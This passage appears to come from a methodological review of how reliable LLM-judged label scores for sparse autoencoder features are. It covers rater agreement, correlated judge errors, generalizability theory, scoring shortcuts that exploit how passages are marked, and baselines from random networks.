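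To show that two raters are equivalent, researchers must first decide the largest difference they would tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If they would tolerate a difference of 0.1 in kappa, Bland's formula implies that they need more than 1,700 passages for an 80% chance of doing so, even if the two true kappas are equal.

Agreement between people is also a low standard when they often disagree. A kappa of 0.487 may mean that the labels were vague, that some passages were borderline, or that one person was careless. A model that makes fewer random mistakes than either person would agree with each of them more than they agree with each other. Lasy and colleagues found this pattern, but it would take far more data to establish that the model made fewer random mistakes.

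### A test for replacing human annotators

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs no minimum kappa. It tests whether a model represents a group of annotators at least about as well as a member of that group does.

The test needs at least three people who have judged the same items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether the model's answer or that person's answer is closer to the others' answers. If they are equally close, both get credit. Because the model is usually cheaper, it may do slightly worse than the person, by less than a margin called ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers. A significance test then checks whether the person's advantage is smaller than ε. The researcher repeats this for each person, correcting for multiple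 tests, and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose four people judge 100 passages, and one of them is set aside for comparison with the model. The model's judgments are closer than that person's to the other three people's on 8 passages, further away on 12 and equally close on 80. The person's advantage is 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045. The model clearly succeeds with an ε of 0.2. With an ε of 0.1, it narrowly fails (p = 0.09) because 100 passages are too few to rule out a true advantage of 0.1 or more, even though the measured advantage is only 0.04.

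This procedure corrects the mistake of treating a lack of evidence as a sign of equivalence. It still has cutoffs, ε and the requirement to beat half the annotators, but ε at least has a meaning that researchers can debate.

The result also depends on how common active passages are. If 15% of the passages are active, as in the main scoring procedure that Lasy and colleagues used, a program that calls every passage silent will be wrong on 15% of them. Even against people who never make a mistake, its disadvantage is 0.15. That is within an ε of 0.2, so the program would pass with enough passages. Researchers could prevent this by testing active and silent passages separately.

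A model that passes the test may still order the features differently from a human annotator. Jin and colleagues gave their three annotators the same passages, so the test applies to their data. An annotator can be closer than GPT-5-mini to the other two only on passages where that annotator and GPT-5-mini gave different answers, which were at most 3.3% of the passages. GPT-5-mini would therefore pass easily, even with an ε of 0.1, although its feature scores correlate at only 0.63 with one annotator's. Someone who cares about the ordering should run the test on feature scores instead of single predictions.

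### Whether low agreement is only a matter of severity

Raters often differ in how strictly they score. In the intruder task, the human raters mostly gave features higher scores than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose consider this a good sign because it suggests the model was not relying on convoluted patterns that people cannot see. But it also means that more features would clear a given score cutoff with a human rater. When Jin and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the average score fell by 0.002 to 0.009 for all five kinds of SAE they tested, and their ranking stayed the same.

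The gap can be much larger when raters grade quality on a scale. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade five language models' interpretations of interviews from 1 to 5. Claude's average grade was higher than the human average for every model, by 0.9 points overall. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.60, but with only five models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28).

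Researchers sometimes use severity to explain low agreement because it does not affect ordering. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about parts of image models, such as "What does dimension 47 encode?" Nine evaluators, grouped as beginners, intermediates and experts, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness and usefulness. Their task resembled grading labels, although the model parts were not SAE features.

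For the first of two image models, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.021 across the seven qualities, and the ICC averaged 0.066. Yet 78.4% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. Chouman and colleagues cite this as evidence that the evaluators agreed about the relative quality of the answers but were calibrated differently, with experts rating 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than beginners.

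That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average rating was about 4, so most ratings must have been 3, 4 or 5. Evaluators who ignored the answers and picked ratings at random, with 35% fives, 40% fours, 20% threes, 4% twos and 1% ones, would average 4.04 and show almost the same agreement as in the study.

| | Reported | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Identical ratings | 32.1% | 32.4% |
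| Within one point | 78.4% | 78.1% |

The differences between the groups are also too small to explain the low coefficients. For this image model, beginners gave an average rating of 4.17, intermediates 4.11 and experts 3.76. If the ratings were as spread out as the random ones above, these differences would account for about 4% of the variance, and removing them would raise the ICC from 0.066 to about 0.069.

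Individual evaluators may differ more than the group averages do. But if they disagreed only because some were stricter than others, the average scores of two randomly chosen evaluators would typically have to be almost a full point apart. A consistency ICC, which ignores constant differences between evaluators, would show whether strictness explains the disagreement. Chouman and colleagues report only ICC(2,1), which counts those differences as error, and a version of it for averaged ratings.

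The other evidence is Kendall's W, which measures how similarly several people rank the same things, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.260 for one image model and 0.083 for the other. The rankings are of the seven qualities, so W measures whether evaluators agreed in, for example, scoring coherence above usefulness, not whether they preferred the same answers. With nine evaluators and seven qualities, 0.083 is no more agreement than chance would produce (p ≈ 0.6).

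The evaluators may have been careful, since even careful ratings would have a low ICC if the answers were all about equally good. But the ratings cannot show which answers were better, and the calibration explanation does not change that.

The same study shows that a model's severity can vary by criterion. For the first image model, GPT-5.1's ratings averaged 0.24 points higher than people's. It rated comprehensibility 0.76 points higher than people did but correctness 0.19 points lower, which moved correctness from third place in the human ratings to last in its own. Subtracting 0.24 from all its ratings would therefore not make them match the human ones.

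### Whether agreement between models is independent evidence

Averaging several raters' scores reduces random error. In the interview study, a single person's ratings had an ICC of 0.49 to 0.55, depending on the criterion, and the average of three people's ratings reached 0.74 to 0.78. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that raters share. If language models tend to make the same mistakes, a panel of them can agree strongly and still be wrong.

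*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak raters with strong ones may make a panel's errors more alike.

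One way to express the cost is to ask how many independent raters a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n raters' errors have an average correlation of r, the raters provide n/(1 + (n − 1)r) effective votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an r of 0.391 for nine models, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

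*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling products for online shops, found a correlation (r) of 0.36 among 21 combinations of models and prompts, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from another family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand raters would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The panel still did better than any single member, but it provided much less evidence than 21 independent raters would have.

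Raters that are different types of model may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a separate class of systems called decision models made correlated errors, and that they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Shared training is one possible reason, but the paper also lists unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, and disagreement among those raters. Some of the apparent shared error may therefore come from the human labels.

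None of these studies involved feature labels, where the problem is somewhat less serious. In quiz grading, a model judge often replaces the answer key, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models for this reason. Detection and fuzzing check predictions against the feature's real activation, so two models that make the same wrong prediction both lose a point.

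Raters' scores for a feature label may agree only because the raters share a weakness. For example, if a feature is active on words with exactly nine letters and every model rater is bad at counting letters, all of them would give an accurate label a low score, while a patient person would give it a high one. The correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 that Jin and colleagues report between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 would not reveal this problem, which is a particular concern because both models come from OpenAI. Researchers can measure shared error directly because the activations are known. They can mark each prediction as right or wrong, correlate the errors of different raters, including people, and look at the passages that every model got wrong.

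### When disagreement is informative

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement, treated so far as a defect in the scores, is often a property of the material. They had a crowd annotate medical sentences and found that disagreement tended to indicate ambiguous sentences. In their view, disagreement can come from the annotator, the text or the categories, and a single agreement coefficient does not separate these sources. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes a similar case for natural language processing in general and recommends keeping individual judgements instead of reducing them to a majority vote.

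In the test prompt that Jin and colleagues print, for example, a feature is labeled as active on words for round or circular shapes, including "round" itself. One of the 15 test passages is about "the eleventh round" of a competition. A rater who thinks the feature represents the shape will reject this passage, and one who thinks it represents the word will accept it. If raters split on passages like this, the label is ambiguous between the two meanings, and the researcher knows what to fix.

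Features can also change meaning with the strength of activation. In a variant of the intruder task, Paulo and Belrose used five passages that all activated the feature, four from its strongest tenth and one from its weakest. Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Raters who expect every passage to resemble the strongest examples may reject weak ones that other raters accept, and an average score wouldn't show why they disagreed.

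Disagreement between raters is informative only if it has a pattern. Suppose ten raters judge several passages in which "round" means a stage of a competition. If the same five accept every passage, the label probably has two readings. If a different five accept each passage, guessing is a better explanation. Two raters, as in the study by Lasy and colleagues, are too few to tell these cases apart, and repeated runs of one model measure only how much that model's answers vary. Chouman and colleagues call the gap between experts and beginners "a feature, not a bug", but it accounts for only a small part of the disagreement in their data, and the rest has no known pattern.

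The argument also applies to feature labels only up to a point, because a researcher can look up whether a feature is active on a passage about the eleventh round. When people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, there may be no correct answer.

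## How far label scores move when the procedure changes

A researcher can repeat a label score after changing the rater, the test passages, the collection of text they come from, the explainer that writes the label, or the label's wording. A score that hardly moves under one of these changes may move a lot under another.

### A separate reliability for each kind of repeat

In the early 1960s, Lee Cronbach and two colleagues developed generalizability theory to deal with measurements that have several sources of error. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) explains it with the example of weighing a person. A reading might be taken at 11:00 a.m. by Nurse Thompson on the scales in Dr. King's office. The paper calls the time of day, the observer and the scales facets. The investigator would normally have accepted a reading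 from another nurse or other scales, and the average over all acceptable readings is the person's universe score, which replaces the true score of classical test theory.

Which readings are acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a person's typical weight treats hourly changes as error, but someone studying those changes does not. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, write that there is "no universally correct or optimal definition" of a repeat, so the investigator has to choose one.

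Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, give an example with real data. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters graded the survivors' anxiety from each interview. Lasting differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84. Another 1.82 came from survivors who seemed more anxious with one interviewer than with the other, 0.27 from survivors whom the two raters graded differently, and 1.58 from everything else. If a study uses one interviewer and one rater, the reliability of the survivors' order is:

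1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82 + 0.27 + 1.58) = 0.33

If the researcher only wants to know how anxious the survivors seem to one particular interviewer, the 1.82 becomes part of what the study is trying to measure. It is then added to the numerator, and the reliability of the same grades rises to 3.66/5.51, or 0.66.

The separate variances also show that adding interviewers would raise reliability more than adding raters. With four grades per survivor, one interviewer and four raters would give a reliability of 0.45, while four interviewers and one rater would give 0.62. With a single interviewer, no number of raters could raise reliability above about 0.50.

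For label scores, features take the place of the survivors. The facets are the text collection (corpus), the passages sampled from it, the explainer, the wording of the label, and the rater.

### What van der Ben and colleagues found

Van der Ben and colleagues changed the first four of these facets one at a time. They used SAE features from Pythia-160M, a small open model, and from Apertus-8B, which is about 50 times larger, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. By default, Google's Gemini Flash was the explainer and was given the ten passages from the Pile, a text corpus, that activated the feature most. Gemini Flash also scored every label, so the rater never changed.

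To vary the corpus, they wrote and scored new labels using the Pile, C4 (a collection of web pages), Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. They also made five random draws of ten passages from the 100 on which each feature was most active, and wrote a new label for each draw. They compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as explainers, giving both the same ten passages. Finally, they reworded each label three times and tested all four versions on the same passages.

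In the table, the first ICC in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
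| Wording | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Most differences between features in detection and simulation scores persisted when the wording of the labels changed, but almost none did when the passages or the corpus changed. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the rewordings, which could have made the scores look more stable. When GPT-4o mini reworded the Pythia labels instead, detection still had an ICC of 0.868 and simulation 0.797, while purity fell from 0.650 to 0.459.

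Fuzzing had a low ICC everywhere, even when only the wording changed. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that it responds to surface wording more than to meaning. Another explanation is that the rater could hardly do the task. Mean fuzzing scores were about 0.56 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, and guessing gives 0.50. Scores based mostly on guesses will change each time the test is repeated, even with the same wording. Repeating the scoring with nothing changed would have distinguished the two explanations, but none of the experiments did this.

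Van der Ben and colleagues also compared lists of the ten highest-scoring features. They divided the overlap between two lists by the overlap expected from random lists, so 1 means chance. For detection on Pythia, rewording gave 42.87, which corresponds to nine shared features out of ten. New draws gave 2.09 on Pythia and 0.99 on Apertus, so two lists shared fewer than one feature on average.

The top-ten lists from two different explainers shared only one feature for detection on Pythia, despite an ICC of 0.747. Ties may be part of the reason. Detection uses yes-or-no answers on ten active and ten silent passages, so one passage changes the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of the scores in this experiment. Many features must therefore have tied, and a single passage, or the way the software breaks ties, could decide which of them made the list.

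Finally, Van der Ben and colleagues estimated how much variance in the scores came from each change and compared it with the variance between three types of SAE. For detection on Pythia, the corpus accounted for 60%, the draw for 20%, the explainer for 11%, the wording for 8% and the type of SAE for 1%. For simulation and purity, the draw had the largest share, at 47% to 63%. The type of SAE accounted for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. They conclude that when papers report different scores for different SAEs, the procedure may be the cause rather than the SAEs.

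These percentages are not shares of all the variation in scores. They add up to about 100% without including the lasting differences between features. (The paper's text also gives slightly different figures from its table, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of the draw on simulation scores for Pythia.)

### Similar errors with very different ICCs

Because an ICC also depends on how much the features differ, a low value does not have to mean that scores moved a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues report the standard deviation of the scores in each condition, which makes it possible to separate the two. Multiplying the variance by the ICC gives the lasting differences between features, and the rest is the movement of individual scores. The results for detection on Pythia, converted back to standard deviations, are approximately:

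| What changes | ICC | Lasting differences between features | Movement of a feature's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.824 | 0.100 | 0.046 |
| Explainer | 0.747 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
| Draw | 0.178 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| Corpus | 0.151 | 0.044 | 0.105 |

A new draw moved a typical score by 0.051 and a new wording moved it by 0.046, each about as much as one passage contributes to the score. The ICCs are far apart because the features in the wording experiment differed from each other about four times as much as those in the draw experiment. On Apertus, a new draw moved a typical score by 0.047 (ICC 0.071) and a new wording moved it by 0.043 (ICC 0.926). On both models, changing the explainer moved detection scores less than rewording did, although its ICC was lower.

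Part of the larger spread in the wording experiment comes from its design. All four versions of a label were tested on the same passages, so a feature that got easy passages by chance scored well every time, and the ICC could not separate this from a lasting difference between features. Using a single interviewer in the anxiety study had the same effect. An ICC of 0.824 for wording therefore does not mean that the features would keep the same order on new passages.

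The low ICC for draws is still a problem for anyone who wants to rank these features. If lasting differences between features are about half the size of the error, a single detection score is weak evidence of which of two features has the better label. But comparing ICCs between rows does not show which change affects the scores most. On Apertus, detection had a higher ICC across corpora (0.414) than across draws from one corpus (0.071), even though changing the corpus also changes the passages.

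### When all the scores move together

Four of the ICCs for new draws are negative. Van der Ben and colleagues take the one for simulation to mean that the rankings were "less consistent than chance", but the mean scores in the five draws suggest a different explanation.

| Mean score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
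| Simulation, Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Purity, Pythia | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
| Purity, Apertus | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |
| Detection, Pythia | 0.611 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.618 | 0.616 |

The mean simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.124 to 0.522. If each feature had its own independent random passages, chance differences would mostly cancel out over more than 200 features, and the mean would typically vary by about 0.02. The means for Apertus, a different model with different features, rose and fell in almost the same way as Pythia's.

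Something about each draw must have affected most features at once. The software may have used the same random numbers for every feature, picking, say, the 3rd, 17th and 42nd most active passages for each. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect the test passages, because scores changed even when labels did not. In three of the draws, one Pythia feature got the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. Its detection score was 0.650 in all three.

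Shavelson and Webb note that negative variance estimates can come from sampling error or from a model that does not fit the data. The one-way ICC assumes that each feature has its own draws, so it counts any change in a feature's score as error, even when all features shift by the same amount and their order stays the same. A large enough shared shift can push the ICC below zero. Removing the shift with the reported means and standard deviations gives ICCs for simulation of roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which means the order of the features was barely repeatable but no worse than chance.

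### Whether a corpus effect is an error

When a feature scores well on one corpus and badly on another, the cause may be the feature itself, as Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. One Pythia feature got a label about bacterial species and infection on the Pile, and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. The simulation scores were 0.874 and 0.793, so each label worked fairly well on its own corpus. A researcher who studies only code could treat the corpus as fixed and would have no reason to count the difference as error, but someone who wants a single label for all text would have to count it.

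Van der Ben and colleagues reply that specialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the ICC stays low even between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. That is a good argument, but part of the disagreement must come from the change of passages rather than the change of corpus. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it used only one set of passages per feature from each corpus. Drawing several sets from each would separate them, since a specialised feature should consistently score higher on the same corpus.

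They also say that the top-ten lists for simulation on the Pile and C4 overlapped 0.68 times as much as chance. With about 190 features, two lists that share no features would score 0 and two that share one would score about 2, so 0.68 must be an average over several pairs of lists. It matches the value in the paper's table for all four corpora together on Pythia, so it is not separate evidence about the Pile and C4, which are similar.

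### Single features and averages over features

Researchers who compare SAEs usually compare mean scores over many features, and a mean can be reliable even if the individual scores are not:

variance of the mean = shared variance + feature-specific variance / number of features

For detection on Pythia, a new draw typically moves a feature's score by 0.051. If these movements are independent, the mean over 250 features typically moves by only 0.051/√250, or about 0.003. Two SAEs whose mean detection scores differ by 0.03 would then be easy to tell apart, even though an ICC of 0.178 is far too low to rank their features from one draw. Shifts shared by all features do not average out. If an explainer's vague style lowers every label's score by 0.05, the mean will be 0.05 too low no matter how many features are scored.

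The variance comparison by van der Ben and colleagues mixes these two levels. Features in one SAE have no counterparts in another, so the variance between SAE types reflects differences between averages. The variance due to the procedure mostly reflects changes in the scores of single features. For example, the corpus accounted for 60% of the variance in detection on Pythia, although the mean score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. A comparison of averages is not shown to be unreliable just because the scores of single features change by more than the difference between the averages.

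A fairer test is to compare averages with averages. The table shows the largest gap between mean scores on Pythia for each change.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE type | 0.154 | 0.021 |
| Explainer | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Wording | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Corpus | 0.138 | 0.033 |
| Draw | 0.646 | 0.018 |

These gaps are only a rough guide, since five draws have more chances to differ than two explainers, but they support part of the paper's conclusion. Changing the corpus moved the averages about as much as changing the type of SAE, and for simulation, changing the draw moved them four times as much. Swapping these two explainers or rewording the labels moved them much less. If two papers use different corpora or draws, a difference between their mean scores could easily come from the procedure.

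Within one paper, a shift that affects all SAEs equally cancels out when the researcher subtracts one mean score from another. The procedure can still distort the comparison if it favours some SAEs, for example if one type scores higher on the Pile and another on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus, draw, explainer and wording for only one type, BatchTopK, so their experiments cannot show whether a different procedure would have reversed the ranking.

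The Apertus results also suggest that the choice of features matters. BatchTopK had a mean detection score of 0.700, compared with 0.619 and 0.618 for the other two types. New draws, explainers or wordings changed the mean far less, by at most 0.006. But the same BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.703 in the wording experiment and only 0.617 in the explainer experiment, although Gemini Flash wrote the labels from the Pile in both. The two experiments may have included different kinds of features. Only about half of the features that were active on the Pile had ten active passages, and a score based on two or three passages behaves differently from one based on ten. Such differences in the features included could also explain some of BatchTopK's apparent advantage.

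A variance is also hard to estimate from a handful of cases. Shavelson and Webb call unstable variance estimates the "Achilles heel" of generalizability theory. If the three types of SAE were a random sample from a normal population, a 95% interval for the true variance between types would run from about a quarter of the estimate to almost 40 times it. For two explainers, the upper limit would be about 1,000 times the estimate. Van der Ben and colleagues report an interval of 0% to 3% for the SAE type's share of the variance in detection on Pythia, which is too narrow to include this uncertainty. Their data cover only three SAE types and two explainers, so they give little indication of how much others might differ.

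### Averaging over several draws

A researcher who needs reliable scores for single features can average over several draws. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how many this will take. To raise detection on Pythia from its single-draw ICC of 0.178 to 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" range begins, the number is:

draws = 0.75 × (1 − 0.178) / (0.178 × (1 − 0.75)) = 13.9

So the researcher needs about 14 draws per feature. Averaging them cuts the typical error from 0.051 to 0.014, while the lasting differences between features stay at 0.024. The 95% confidence interval for the ICC runs from 0.126, which would require 21 draws, to 0.232, which would require 10. On Apertus, where the ICC was 0.071, reaching the same target takes 40 draws.

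The calculation assumes that errors in different draws are independent and about equally large, and that every draw measures the same lasting differences between features. Errors that recur in every draw violate the first assumption. For example, a rater who cannot count letters will underrate a correct label about nine-letter words every time. If all 14 draws use the same corpus, explainer and rater, the average will be repeatable with new passages from that corpus, but it may still change with another explainer.

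Each draw in these experiments also produced a new label, so an average over 14 draws measures how well the explainer tends to label the feature, not how good any one label is. To score a particular label, a researcher would have to keep it fixed and redraw only the test passages. The reliability of that procedure could be higher or lower than 0.178, so it could need a different number of draws.

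## Whether a repeatable score shows that a label is right

Reliability limits how valid a score can be. By the attenuation formula, a score with a reliability of 0.81 should not correlate with anything else at more than √0.81, or 0.90. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels, detection scores on Apertus had an ICC of 0.926. That allows a correlation of up to 0.96 with the labels' actual quality, but the correlation could also be 0, because the formula sets no lower limit.

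Artstein and Poesio noted that consistent judgements can still be wrong. In several recent experiments, labels received high scores that are poor evidence for the conclusions people draw from them.

### Counting marks instead of reading the label

In fuzzing, the rater judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a simple rule could do this without using the label or the words in the passage. The data were 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features with their labels and scores. In a typical run, a language model had judged 20 passages that activate the feature and five that do not.

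The software that prepared the passages marked tokens differently in active and silent ones. In an active passage, it marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the highest in that passage. A silent passage has no activations, so the software marked tokens at arbitrary positions. It marked as many as the average number of active tokens in the active passages, rounded up, counting even those too weakly active to be marked there. Silent passages therefore had more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in active passages.

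Chen's rule is to answer "no" if a passage has the number of marks that the software gives to silent passages, and "yes" otherwise. For one feature, every active passage had one mark and every silent passage had two, so the rule was correct for all 25. Across all the runs, its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and silent passages) was 0.969. The language models, which had both the label and the text, averaged 0.838.

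A rater would not normally know how many marks the silent passages get. After seeing the data, Chen found another rule that doesn't need this number: answer "yes" whenever a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. This rule reached 0.905, and on 500 new features it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. In 27 runs on a second model, Gemma 2 2B, it was ahead by 0.04, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.13 to 0.17.

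Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by rerunning a version of the scoring software. Every rebuilt run had its passages in the same order as the stored run, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right too.

Simulation has a different weakness. In 91% of the stored active passages, the strongest activation is on the ninth of 17 tokens, because the software centers the passage on it. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. Detection in *SAEBench*, the procedure in the beekeeping example, uses passages with no marks to count.

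### Why repeating the test does not reveal the problem

Van der Ben and colleagues changed the procedure and checked whether the scores changed. As Chen points out, that design cannot detect a clue that is present under every setting, because the clue adds no variance. For example, if the clue adds 0.1 to every score on every repeat, the ICC stays the same.

The clue can even raise the ICC if it helps more with some features than with others. Suppose the real differences in label quality have a variance of 0.01 and so do the errors, giving an ICC of 0.5. If the clue adds differences between features that are unrelated to the real ones, stay the same on every repeat, and have a variance of 0.02, the ICC rises to 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. This reaches the start of Koo and Li's "good" range, although label quality now explains only a quarter of the variation, down from half.

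Chen proposes reporting two numbers beside each label score. The first is the best score that any rule gets on the same passages without using the label. The second is the rater's score when each feature is given another feature's label. The original score counts as evidence about the label only if it beats the first number and the second number does not.

Chen tested whether a rater could meet this standard by cutting new passages at random positions, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in a passage. The rater was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its simulation scores averaged 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while always picking the central token scored 0.003. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

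These checks show that the rater is using the label, but a mediocre label could pass them. "Insects" would be a poor label for the beekeeping feature, yet it would easily outscore a shuffled label about football positions.

### Whether the raters used the clues

A rule can beat the language models even if they do not use the same trick, so Chen looked for signs of it in their answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked. This suggests that it followed the position of the marks, although such passages may also be harder to judge. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 4 points and could be due to chance. Neither model seemed to be counting marks.

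Chen then removed the clue by marking silent passages in the same patterns as active ones. The counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 when Chen reran it on the original passages and only 0.001 lower after the change, so its score did not depend on the marks.

That still doesn't prove the model was using the label. It was given five passages at a time, and if the marked words in most of them were similar, it could have rejected the one that differed. Shuffling the labels would test for this as well.

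Chen says these results do not show that published rankings are wrong. In a test planned in advance, Jev's scores for 49 features on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new ones, and only 0.51 with the scores of the central-token rule. By the criterion Chen had set, this did not show that the clue had distorted the ranking. But the test may not be very sensitive. When Chen planted a position clue in half the features, their scores rose but their order hardly changed, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real change in ranking.

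Chen also rescored two SAEs for which an earlier paper had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the mark clues changed the gap between them by 0.004. However, the new rater had not reproduced the published gap even with the clues, so this only weakly supports the original ranking.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Even when a rater uses the label properly, a high score may not show that an SAE has found a concept the language model learned, although researchers often treat interpretable features as a sign that it has. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Llama 3.1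 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE.

The fuzzing and detection scores were often similar for trained and random networks. They were close to chance only in a control in which the researchers replaced each token with fresh random noise every time it appeared. A random network, by contrast, turns the word "papers" into much the same pattern each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that pattern.

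One feature from an untrained Pythia model is active on the word "papers". The passages that activate it most strongly are about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. Its label mentions the word "papers" and adds that the word often refers to written documents. A rater could use this label to find active passages quite well and would deserve a high score. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has a concept of documents, because it is responding to a string of letters.

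To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₜ · log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a high label score. In random networks, entropy stayed lower, and features with higher entropy tended to have worse label scores. Entropy and the label score together separated trained from random networks better than the score alone. However, entropy does not directly measure abstraction, since the noise control also had high entropy.

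Label scores do sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues found this in 2023 for networks with a single layer. In Heap and colleagues' own results, random networks also scored lower among the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger. They claim only that a high average label score does not show that SAEs have learned something from a trained network, not that SAEs learn nothing from one.

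### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction throughout training. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, these features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. The scores come from a single run with 200 features per SAE.

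This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a detection score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and it could still learn in this version because only the decoder's directions were restricted.

The directions were not very random either, because training could move them as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to any particular concept. But a direction that starts at right angles to a concept can still reach a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6, with it. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

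A better test of label scores is the version with a frozen random encoder, where training could adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder. About 30% of these features scored above 0.7. The share was far higher for the normal SAE, so detection scores do respond to what the encoder learns. But a feature with a randomly chosen activity pattern still has a fair chance of scoring above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

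### Features that miss texts they should respond to

A label such as "beekeeping" suggests that the feature is active whenever a text is about beekeeping. Detection hardly tests this, because its active passages are ones on which the feature fired and its other passages are mostly random text. Suppose one passage in 2,000 is about beekeeping and the feature responds to only half of them. The chance that ten random passages include a beekeeping passage the feature missed is about 0.25%, so such misses will almost never lower the detection score.

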